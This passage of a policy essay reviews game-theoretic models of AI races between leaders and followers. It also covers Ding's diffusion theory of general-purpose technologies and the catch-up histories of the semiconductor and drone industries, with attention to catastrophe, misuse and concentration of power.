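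Their most important result concerns when a follower will gamble on an immature system. In a simplified example, a follower that waits is sure to lose, while one that uses its immature system now has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. The follower values a win at 0, a disaster at −1 and a loss at −e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, its expected payoff is −0.8 if it waits and −(0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) = −0.58 if it gambles, so it gambles. At an enmity of 0.2, the payoffs are −0.2 and −0.22, so it waits. The full model adds the possibility of catching up, but the logic is similar. A lead is safe if the follower doesn't much mind losing or is so far behind that gambling is hopeless. If the follower is hostile and fairly capable, a clear lead can be more dangerous than a tie, because a follower that draws level can get the same performance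 from a version it understands better.

This contradicts the table above, where any increase in the lead helps until the leader is completely safe. There is a little evidence from experiments with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Executives and generals may behave differently from experimental subjects, but the result supports the idea that those who are behind in a race are tempted to gamble too.

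Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if each use carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, and avoid using it if the chance is above about 20%. A safety advance that lowers the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Larger advances help, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, since the states may already be using the most powerful version.

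### Models that separate development from release

Two models from 2026 directly address the gap between building a system and releasing it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady, slower rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a pace that matches the progress of safety knowledge. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

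Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between developing a model and deploying it. During the delay, the model is invisible to the rival, earns no money and creates no danger. The delay still makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can exceed a shared pace without its rival noticing. If safety improves at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In some intermediate cases, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is below a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

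Openness therefore reduces danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can increase danger in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. This is because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so they can only use information to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, so they can use information to respond to cheating before the cheater benefits. AI companies are more like these firms, since they release several models a year and watch each other carefully.

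Misuse needs a different kind of formal model, since the people who do the harm aren't racing to build anything. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory that decides when to give a new AI model to a defender and an attacker of the same software. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only needs a working exploit. If both get every new model at the same time, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Moving both from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's losses almost unchanged. Keeping the attacker one generation behind lowers the frequency to 0.26 and cuts the losses by more than a quarter.

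The gap between the two sides therefore protects the defender, and withholding the model from both creates no gap. This is a formal argument for using the preparation window well. For the Mythos release, the calculated best head start is 168 days if there are two flaws to fix and about half that if there is one. Landolt and colleagues took the models' abilities from a panel of five "experts", all played by GPT-5.1, so the number of days deserves little weight. They also assume that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole head start. An open-weight model of similar ability would end it early, so the policy's success depends heavily on how long followers take to catch up.

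### When the followers' systems count too

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower can cause a disaster if the leader's attempt fails, but the first success still ends the danger. That assumption makes sense if the first successful system is powerful enough to stop other dangerous systems or defend everyone against them. No system has done that so far, and the leading companies still have close rivals. Such a system may still arrive, but then the models apply to that last stage and are little help in understanding the systems that come before it.

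The assumption that only the winner fields its system matters a great deal. Take two teams with enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The follower, trying to compete, chooses a level of 0.4. If the follower also fields its system six months later without further testing, and the two risks are independent, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 68% (1 − 0.8 × 0.4).

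| Case | Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's system counts | 20% | – | 20% |
| The follower fields its system too | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| The leader makes its own system completely safe | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Defenders use the six months to halve the follower's risk | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| The follower adopts the leader's precautions | 20% | 20% | 36% |

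In the original model, a longer lead makes the leader's system safer, but this is now the least useful of the three improvements. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader is completely safe and the follower's safety level is 0.5, so extending the lead further leaves the chance of disaster at 50%. The six months help only if somebody uses them to make the follower's system less dangerous.

A follower that expects to come second might instead relax and test more, or learn from the leader's mistakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a related case, in which overall safety is a weighted average of both states' precautions, and find that states take less care than when only the winner's precautions count. Each state's precautions still slow it down just as much, but it gets only part of the benefit. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, they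 choose 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's counted, provided that they wouldn't have been completely safe in that case.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the leader starts 12 months ahead and the follower keeps racing. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe if the leader also races, and if it instead pauses for as long as it can and works on safety.

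| The follower's safety learning | Leader races | Leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as the leader's | 99% | 94% |
| As fast as the leader's | 94% | 62% |
| Half as fast, but it adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

The leader's pause helps very little in the top row and a great deal in the bottom one. In another scenario, where the leader keeps its lead throughout, the chance of catastrophe is 87%, of which 51 points come from the leader's systems and 36 from the follower's. If the follower still poses a danger after the leader has finished, the total is 97%. These percentages depend on pessimistic inputs, but the comparison between rows shows that a lead protects other people mainly through what the follower learns from it.

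### The price of a lead

In practice, a company or country has to work for a lead, and its rivals can see it doing so. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves this out because it assigns capabilities at random. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, a government that speeds up to gain time for safety may end up with the same lead as before and less time for safety.

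The effect could be large. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule maximised their joint payoff by setting the share of computing power each may spend on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so the model's result is only the contrast between the two cases. Most of the difference comes from the contest for first place. If all three kept racing but spent a quarter of their computing power on safety, five times the assumed share, the chance of catastrophe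 would fall only from 75% to 54%.

Gan also finds that if all laboratories published their capability research immediately, they would voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. That gives some formal support to Howard's wish to keep the leader from pulling away. It also reverses the usual claim, since the danger in this model comes from the possibility of gaining a lead at all. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete. It also helps foreign rivals outside the agreement.

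### Which assumptions do the work

The models imply fairly clearly that a lead at the research frontier protects people from loss of control only if three conditions hold. The leader must use its lead for safety work. The followers must not become desperate enough to gamble. And either the leader's success must end the danger, or its safety work must reach the followers before they deploy their own systems. If any condition fails, the followers' conduct at the deployment frontier may matter more than the size of the lead.

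The models can't show which frontier produces more of the danger, because the modelers decide that in advance. Armstrong and colleagues treat building an AI and using it as one event. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with a delay, all the danger comes from deployed systems. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using one, and assumes that each accounts for half the risk in the full-speed scenario. These assumptions affect whether slowing down reduces risk. A pause stops the danger from training but not the danger from use, so if use were the only source and nobody learned anything about safety, going slower would only prolong the exposure.

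Other inputs are equally hard to check. Nobody has measured the enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between the United States and China, on a scale from 0 to 1. Concentration of power appears in these models mainly as a benefit to the winner or a harm to the loser. *Racing to the Precipice* assigns no payoff to people outside the race, even though a lead large enough to make the winner careful might also give it power over everyone else. The models also leave out harm that accumulates slowly, because disaster in them is a single event that ends the game.

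Some of the assumptions can be checked against evidence, though. Researchers can measure how quickly followers reproduce a leading capability and examine whether developers test less when a rival is close. They can also study earlier technologies to see whether being first gave a decisive advantage.

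## What studies of technology diffusion show

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in three industrial revolutions, economic leadership went to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, whether or not they had invented them. For example, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes before the First World War, and no other country could match Germany's chemists, but the United States replaced Britain as the world's leading economy. Narayanan and Kapoor use Ding's distinction between innovation and diffusion.

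*China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) lists three characteristics of a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving, it has a wide range of uses, and its benefits depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity, for example, needed better power stations, reorganised factories and household appliances before it added much to economic growth.

### Dyes and machine tools

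Ding's theory competes with the "leading sector" account, in which a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries and collecting near-monopoly profits from them. On that account, a country should pull ahead soon after a breakthrough, thanks to a few new industries. If diffusion matters most, as Ding argues, the gains should take decades and appear across the whole economy.

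The period from 1870 to 1914 is a good test because the leading-sector account points to Germany, with its chemical and electrical industries. Ding attributes America's rise to machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used them in almost every branch of industry. Electricity came too late to explain the change. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says electricity boosted American productivity four decades after the first dynamo. By then, the United States had already overtaken Britain.

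But the United States also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, and a comparison of three countries cannot separate their effects from those of machine tools. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), see stronger support for Ding's argument in the case of Japan. Japan dominated several new industries in the 1980s, including consumer electronics, so the leading-sector account predicted that it would take the lead. It never did, and American businesses adopted computers more widely.

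Another reviewer, David Kang, objects that Japan had too few people to catch up, however it used computers. Ding answers that the challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. These two figures are inconsistent with Ding's estimate that Japan had about half of America's population, since half as many people producing 85% as much each would produce about 43% of America's total output. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates, which overstated Japan's output when the yen was strong. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy, but Ding mainly wants to explain productivity, in which a small country can lead.

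Wei and Solingen also complain that Ding doesn't specify which institutions make diffusion work, and so risks calling institutions effective only because diffusion happened. Ding's explanation is "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give many people enough engineering knowledge to use a technology. Ding says its form has varied, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, but its function has stayed the same. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a function that can take any form is hard to identify before diffusion happens.

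Daniel Drezner doubts that governments can use the theory, because nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has changed the economy, and few politicians will wait decades for the results. Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", because it mostly ignores who wins and who loses when a technology spreads. Ding replies that patent records offer early clues, since researchers can count how many fields have patents that mention a technology. He agrees that the politics need more study, and suggests that diffusion is hard to promote because its benefits are spread thinly. Ding considers it the policymakers' job to put the theory into practice.

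### China's diffusion deficit

A country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at producing new technology but much worse at spreading it. Ding (2024) applied the idea to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. In testimony to the US Senate titled *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) predicted that such a country would struggle to sustain its rise, and gave the postwar Soviet Union as an earlier example of a power that outsiders overrated.

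In an analysis for the Senate, Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion groups. On the innovation indicators, which included the quality of a country's top three universities, China's average rank was 13.8 and America's was 11.9. On the diffusion indicators, which included links between universities and businesses, China's average rank was 47.2 and America's was 26.9. Both countries ranked worse on diffusion than on innovation, but the gap was larger for China.

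China's adoption of information technology looked even worse. The country ranked 83rd in the world on a 2017 index of access and use, 67 places behind the United States. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate, according to 2018 figures. Ding was still relying on both sets of data in November 2024.

In 2023 Ding thought that China's language models trailed by years, but by late 2026 the best were only months behind. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the country as organised around open models and rapid deployment. The Chinese government has an "AI plus" plan to bring AI into areas such as healthcare and education. According to Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026), a court in Shenzhen reported that its judges handled 50% more cases in a year, partly with the help of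 an AI tool, but didn't say how much the tool contributed.

In UBS's *AI diffusion*, a mid-2026 interview with the Swiss bank, Ding said it would be "very surprising" if China led in diffusion, because its businesses lag in cloud computing and in keeping digital records, and are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. His argument about records is a good one, since a model can do little with data kept on paper. His argument about subscriptions is weaker, because companies can download open-weight models for free and so may use AI heavily while spending little on it.

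### From steamships to chatbots

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers many more countries than Ding's case studies. It follows 15 technologies through 166 countries over two centuries and estimates the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Records seldom give the date of arrival, but use tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the curve of use over time.

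Comin and Hobijn's "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" estimates that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Steam and motor ships took more than a century on average, while personal computers, mobile phones and the internet each took less than two decades. The lags shortened throughout the two centuries studied, starting long before computers. The paper also estimates that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

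Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found in 2018 that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. AI may follow the same pattern in an extreme form. A chatbot can reach most countries on the day of its release, so the remaining differences between countries are in how many people use it, how often and for what.

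Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) and the newsletter China Innovation Watch summarise reports from the China Internet Network Information Center, the source of China's official figures. The newsletter also gives an American figure from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) describes surveys of adult internet users, and Fudan University gives a worldwide estimate.

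| Who was counted | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in China | December 2025 | 42.8% (602 million) | China Innovation Watch |
| Everyone in China | End of June 2026 | Over 50% (over 700 million) | Xinhua |
| Working-age adults in the US | November 2025 | 54.6% | China Innovation Watch |
| Online adults in China | 2026 | 89% | S&P Global |
| Online adults in India | 2026 | 86% | S&P Global |
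| Online adults in South Korea | 2026 | 79% | S&P Global |
| The world | Three years after launch | About 53% | Fudan University |

China Innovation Watch concludes that China was behind the United States in late 2025, but the comparison is unfair because the Chinese share includes children and very old people, whom the American share excludes. China has roughly 900 million people between 18 and 64. If nine in ten of China's AI users were in that age group, about 60% of the group used AI, which would put China slightly ahead. The worldwide figure can't be a share of everyone alive, because that would mean more than four billion users.

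The number of AI users in China grew quickly, from 249 million to 602 million during 2025, and by about another 100 million in the first half of 2026. Most of this use seems fairly light, since the most common purpose was getting answers to questions (76% of users). The Wire China reported in early 2026 that China's top models had fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but added that downloaded copies make the comparison difficult.

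Figures for companies vary even more. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. In a McKinsey survey that same year, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business. The Census Bureau's sample includes many small firms, while McKinsey's includes many large ones, which count as users if a single department uses AI. China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* reports that organisations' use of generative AI grew fastest in China and Europe in 2025, which is consistent with China catching up but doesn't show how far behind it still is.

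Ding would ignore most of these surveys. Ding told UBS that when 90% of the businesses in an industry claim to use AI, the figure is more misleading than informative, because people interpret the question differently and embellish their answers. Ding prefers to count job advertisements for AI engineers and the amount of text that models process, though some of that processing is wasteful or recreational.

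### Why some militaries adopt and others don't

A country's income is a poor predictor of whether a particular organisation will adopt a new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz uses adoption-capacity theory to explain why armed forces differ in the innovations they adopt. Each innovation requires a certain amount of money and organisational change. Forces that can't afford it or can't reorganise look for an alternative, such as an alliance with a country that has it. Horowitz judges an organisation's capacity for change by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is, since old organisations accumulate people with reasons to block change.

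Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and reorganisation. Britain's navy pioneered them in the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with them. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but at first required less reorganisation, because air forces already had bombers. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, and many newer groups adopted it, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA, which had their own ways of fighting, did not.

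The theory suggests that different groups will be at the research and deployment frontiers of AI. Few can afford to train a leading model, but using one is cheap, so the main obstacle to using one is organisational. Young companies, small military units and criminal gangs should find this easier than ministries and hospitals. An army may also be the first to field an AI system but slow to adopt it throughout its branches, a gap Ding mentioned to the Senate.

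### From growth to danger

None of this research measures catastrophe. Ding told the Senate that the argument about diffusion concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He also said that a focus on innovation may be right for military power. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that the deployment frontier matters more for risk is therefore going further than Ding does.

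The findings apply best to harm that accumulates slowly, because wide use multiplies exposure. If a fixed share of users came to depend too heavily on chatbots, user growth in China during 2025 alone would have multiplied the number of such people by 2.4. Comin and Mestieri's result suggests that intensity of use may matter more than the number of users. A doctor who consults a model about every patient is more exposed to its errors than a hundred people who occasionally ask it for recipes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes that countries should compete on the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that embedding AI throughout Chinese society could speed up both growth and social unrest.

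Organisations' slowness to adopt technology also slows harm from AI, at least where the harm requires them to hand work and decisions to it. Gradual disempowerment can go no faster than courts, banks and ministries reorganise themselves. Accidents may slow it further. Ding points out that safety fears held back nuclear power, and thinks one prominent failure could set AI back by years. But people will hold back only if they notice a harm and blame AI for it, and harm that accumulates slowly is the hardest to notice.

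Average adoption is often a poor measure of misuse risk. A technology used by 1% of a population has barely diffused, but 1% of China's population is 14 million people, and a biological attack might need only one of them. Suicide bombing is cheap and can kill many people, yet most organisations that could use it never do. Ding's account fits ordinary cybercrime better, because cybercrime is a business with many competitors, and the total damage depends on how many of them learn to use the new tools.

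Loss of control may not require diffusion, since it could happen when a single developer uses a dangerous model for its own research. Wei and Solingen ask a related question, whether AI is unique because its self-replication could become the main driver of its diffusion. Ding's reply to the reviewers doesn't address this. Steam engines could not install themselves or train their operators, so if AI systems can rewrite a company's software and teach its staff, the diffusion lags of the past two centuries are a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

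Power could become concentrated in one country or in one company. For countries, Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions suggests that an early lead in invention seldom lasts unless the technology also spreads at home. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Ding's paper on American strategy, therefore describes AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" and rejects the idea of a sprint to artificial general intelligence. But people who expect a sprint think that AI will speed up its own development, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do to nearly the same degree. Ding's evidence can't settle whether they are right, and it doesn't show what happens when a single company gets far ahead.

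## Semiconductors: followers who caught up and followers who did not

A lead in invention can last months or decades, and Ding's theory doesn't predict which. In the chip industry, leads have varied widely in length. Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies started as followers and reached the front. China has spent years trying to do the same, but in late 2026 it is still far behind in the machines that make the best chips.

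### Japan and the memory chip

American companies invented DRAM, the memory chip that holds a computer's working data, and at first dominated the market. *That Competition Is Tough* describes how, on 25 March 1980, Richard Anderson of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard told several hundred American chip executives that his company had found Japanese memory chips failed far less often than American ones. Japanese firms went on to take more than 70% of the world market, and Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, stopped making it in 1985.

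Japanese firms could license American patents, borrow cheaply from friendly banks and join a research programme that their government helped to fund. They also had domestic equipment makers, Nikon and Canon, which had learned to build the machines that print circuits on silicon. DRAM suited a follower with these advantages because it was a standard product, so buyers could switch to whoever made it cheaply and well. Doing so depended largely on yield, the share of the chips on each wafer that work.

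American chipmakers recovered from Japanese competition within about a decade, largely by supplying the American personal computer industry. Most analysts had urged the United States to imitate Japan closely, wrongly believing that its industrial structure and state policy gave it a lasting superiority (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999).

The United States also kept its lead in spreading computers through its economy, which is why Ding uses the case. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) cites Japan's stagnation in the 1990s as a sign that a technological lead doesn't guarantee lasting dominance. That is weak evidence on its own, because the stagnation followed a crash in share and land prices. More simply, American businesses didn't need American memory chips to use computers, which supports Ding's argument.

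### Samsung and TSMC

Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983, several years behind the Japanese, with a design licensed from the American firm Micron. According to *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online history, Samsung had become the world's largest DRAM maker by 1993. By 1995, Korean firms had almost 40% of the market and Japan's share was falling towards the same figure. The history attributes this rise to lower-paid engineers and the patience of the chaebol, Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, which could pay for new factories through years of losses. Korean firms also hired retired Japanese engineers, who brought skills that licences did not cover.

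TSMC took much longer. Taiwan's government set it up in 1987 with the Dutch company Philips, which supplied technology as well as money. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. TSMC started with an outdated process. It was a foundry, a factory that makes only other companies' designs, so customers could trust it with work they would not have shown a rival. Each new customer gave TSMC more volume and more practice. Bown, in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, links the industry's move towards Asia with a change in its business model. In 2018, 31 years after its founding, TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips, ahead of Intel's comparable process. (The figure is the name of a generation, not a measurement, and lower numbers are more advanced.) Taiwan now has over 78% of the world's foundry market.

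Neither company had to build its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Both could buy the same equipment as their competitors and sell to customers around the world. China's chipmakers have lost much of that access.

### China's chips under export controls

SMIC, China's largest foundry, was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, from heise online, repeats a claim that the 7-nanometre process SMIC used in 2023 closely copied TSMC's.

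SMIC has since improved its manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a phone processor that SMIC had made with its third-generation process for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The processor has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*, compared with 108 million for N6, an older TSMC process. But Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, so it is more than five times as efficient. Apple's newer manufacturing process explains only part of the difference, because Huawei's core designs are also behind.

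SMIC's main handicap is lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and none has gone there since. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up its finest patterns in several passes.

Extra passes are expensive because each one can ruin a chip. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip has 20 difficult layers and each pass spoils 1% of the chips. With one pass per layer, 82% of the chips survive, but with four, only 45% do. *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the chip analysts at TechInsights expect SMIC's latest process to have significant yield problems because of the extra passes.

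A different bottleneck, memory, limits Huawei's production of AI processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Epoch AI finds that the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that feed data to the processor, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. DRAM, the product with which Japan and Korea caught up, is therefore now holding China back. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass production of a new generation of DRAM in September 2026, but the two products CXMT announced use a type of memory meant for phones and laptops.

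A follower can increase its output and still fall further behind if the leader grows faster. TrendForce reports an estimate based on what it considers a very optimistic assumption, that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's yearly output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Huawei would be making five times as many chips, so unless those chips became less powerful, Nvidia's total would have to grow at least 12.5-fold.

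Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. One of its systems links 384 processors but draws nearly four times the power of comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Export controls have also left Chinese suppliers with eager customers at home. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 91% of it from China.

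### The machine China cannot buy

An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019.

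Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but no working chips. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names, and the project buys second-hand parts from old ASML machines. China had offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera films each desk, presumably to capture skills that are hard to write down. The story relies on anonymous sources, but according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), Huawei executive Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography.

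Good optics are the hardest part to replace. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to match them. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even China's leading DUV machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. By July 2026, China had begun limited production of its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

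Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that in October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with 90% Chinese components and an output of just over 15 watts. Commercial machines use about 250 watts or more. Korean specialists told Jo (2026) that such announcements may be meant to weaken support for export controls or attract funding (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

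Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ by more than a decade, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Achievement | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | Government target, in Reuters |
| First working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 | People close to the project, in Reuters |
| Commercial EUV light source | 2029–2031 | Langdao Silex, in Tom's Hardware |
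| Large-scale chip production | Late 2030s | Low and colleagues |
| Commercial chip production | 2043 | ASML's 18 years from prototype to product, counted from 2025 |

The last date is probably too late, because China can follow a path that ASML had to discover. The early dates are compatible with the late ones, since building a reliable factory takes much longer than making a few working chips. The Chinese news item *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (快科技, 2026) reports that in November 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking. ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so two years of Chinese work haven't shortened the estimate, though ASML isn't a neutral judge. Fouquet also concedes that excessive restrictions may push China to develop its own technology.

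### Copying a factory and copying a model

Ahmad and Wagner could photograph transistor parts a few nanometres wide inside Huawei's processor. A rival could do the same with a TSMC chip and still be unable to make one. It would need the machines, people who know how to run them, and many months of trial runs, with many wafers spoiled, before the yield became acceptable. It would then have to repeat much of that work for the next generation of chips.

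A finished AI model is much easier to copy than a chip. A stolen copy works as well as the original, with no manufacturing yield to improve, and followers can also use distillation or start from an open-weight model. SMIC shipped a 7-nanometre chip about four years after TSMC did, while the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public one.

Stealing a model's weights is not enough to build the next one. A follower also needs good data and researchers who have learned from failed training runs, and it may have to hire those researchers from the leader, as Korean chipmakers hired Japanese engineers. A company's lead in research may therefore last longer than its lead with any one model. But the research lead would be easier to steal if AI systems came to do most AI research, because the stolen model could do that research for the thief.

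The thief would still need computers to run the model, and in this respect AI resembles the chip industry. A follower with one twentieth of the leader's computing power can run only about one twentieth as many copies of the same model at the same speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that developers of leading models need large numbers of very good AI chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chips run finished models well, but that training new ones on them is difficult. If so, export controls slow China more at the research frontier than at the deployment frontier.

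A national chip shortage protects against some AI risks more than others. It does little to prevent misuse, because a criminal gang may need only one capable model and a few rented processors. It hinders a follower more if the follower wants to run thousands of AI systems as researchers, and it could delay loss of control there, though not at the leading company. It also limits how many people and offices a country's AI can serve, which limits how fast everyday reliance on AI can cause harm.

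The same shortage worsens the concentration of power, because whoever controls the scarce equipment can decide who gets to compete. Bown and Wang (2024) warn that concentrated chip production creates risks of supply disruption and lets governments use trade dependence as a weapon. The controls on ASML's sales show how long such an advantage can last. An AI company whose rivals could soon copy its model would find it harder to keep a comparable advantage with the model alone.

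Followers in the chip industry took sales from their rivals, changed which countries depended on which, and made chips cheaper. A faulty memory chip mainly hurt its buyer, who could count the failures and choose another supplier, as Hewlett-Packard did. Competition therefore gave chipmakers a reason to test more carefully. AI customers can drop a model that does their work badly, but they have much less reason to drop one that endangers other people. No chipmaker had to decide whether to respond to a close rival by shortening a test that protected the public from catastrophe, so the industry's history can't show what AI companies will do when they face that choice.

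## Drones: who invented, who copied and who used them most

Followers built drones from parts that almost anyone can buy, whereas Chinese chipmakers can't make the best chips without a machine that only one company sells. These drones are much simpler than the leaders', and they have done most of the damage in Ukraine.

### Predators, Reapers and the TB2

Israel and the United States led research on military drones. The United States armed its Predator in 2001, and for years it used the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, mostly against militants who had little chance of shooting them down. R&D World counts about 50 strikes between 2001 and 2008 and about 450 between 2009 and 2014. France spent about 15 years trying to copy American and Israeli long-range drones, then gave up in 2013 and bought the Reaper.

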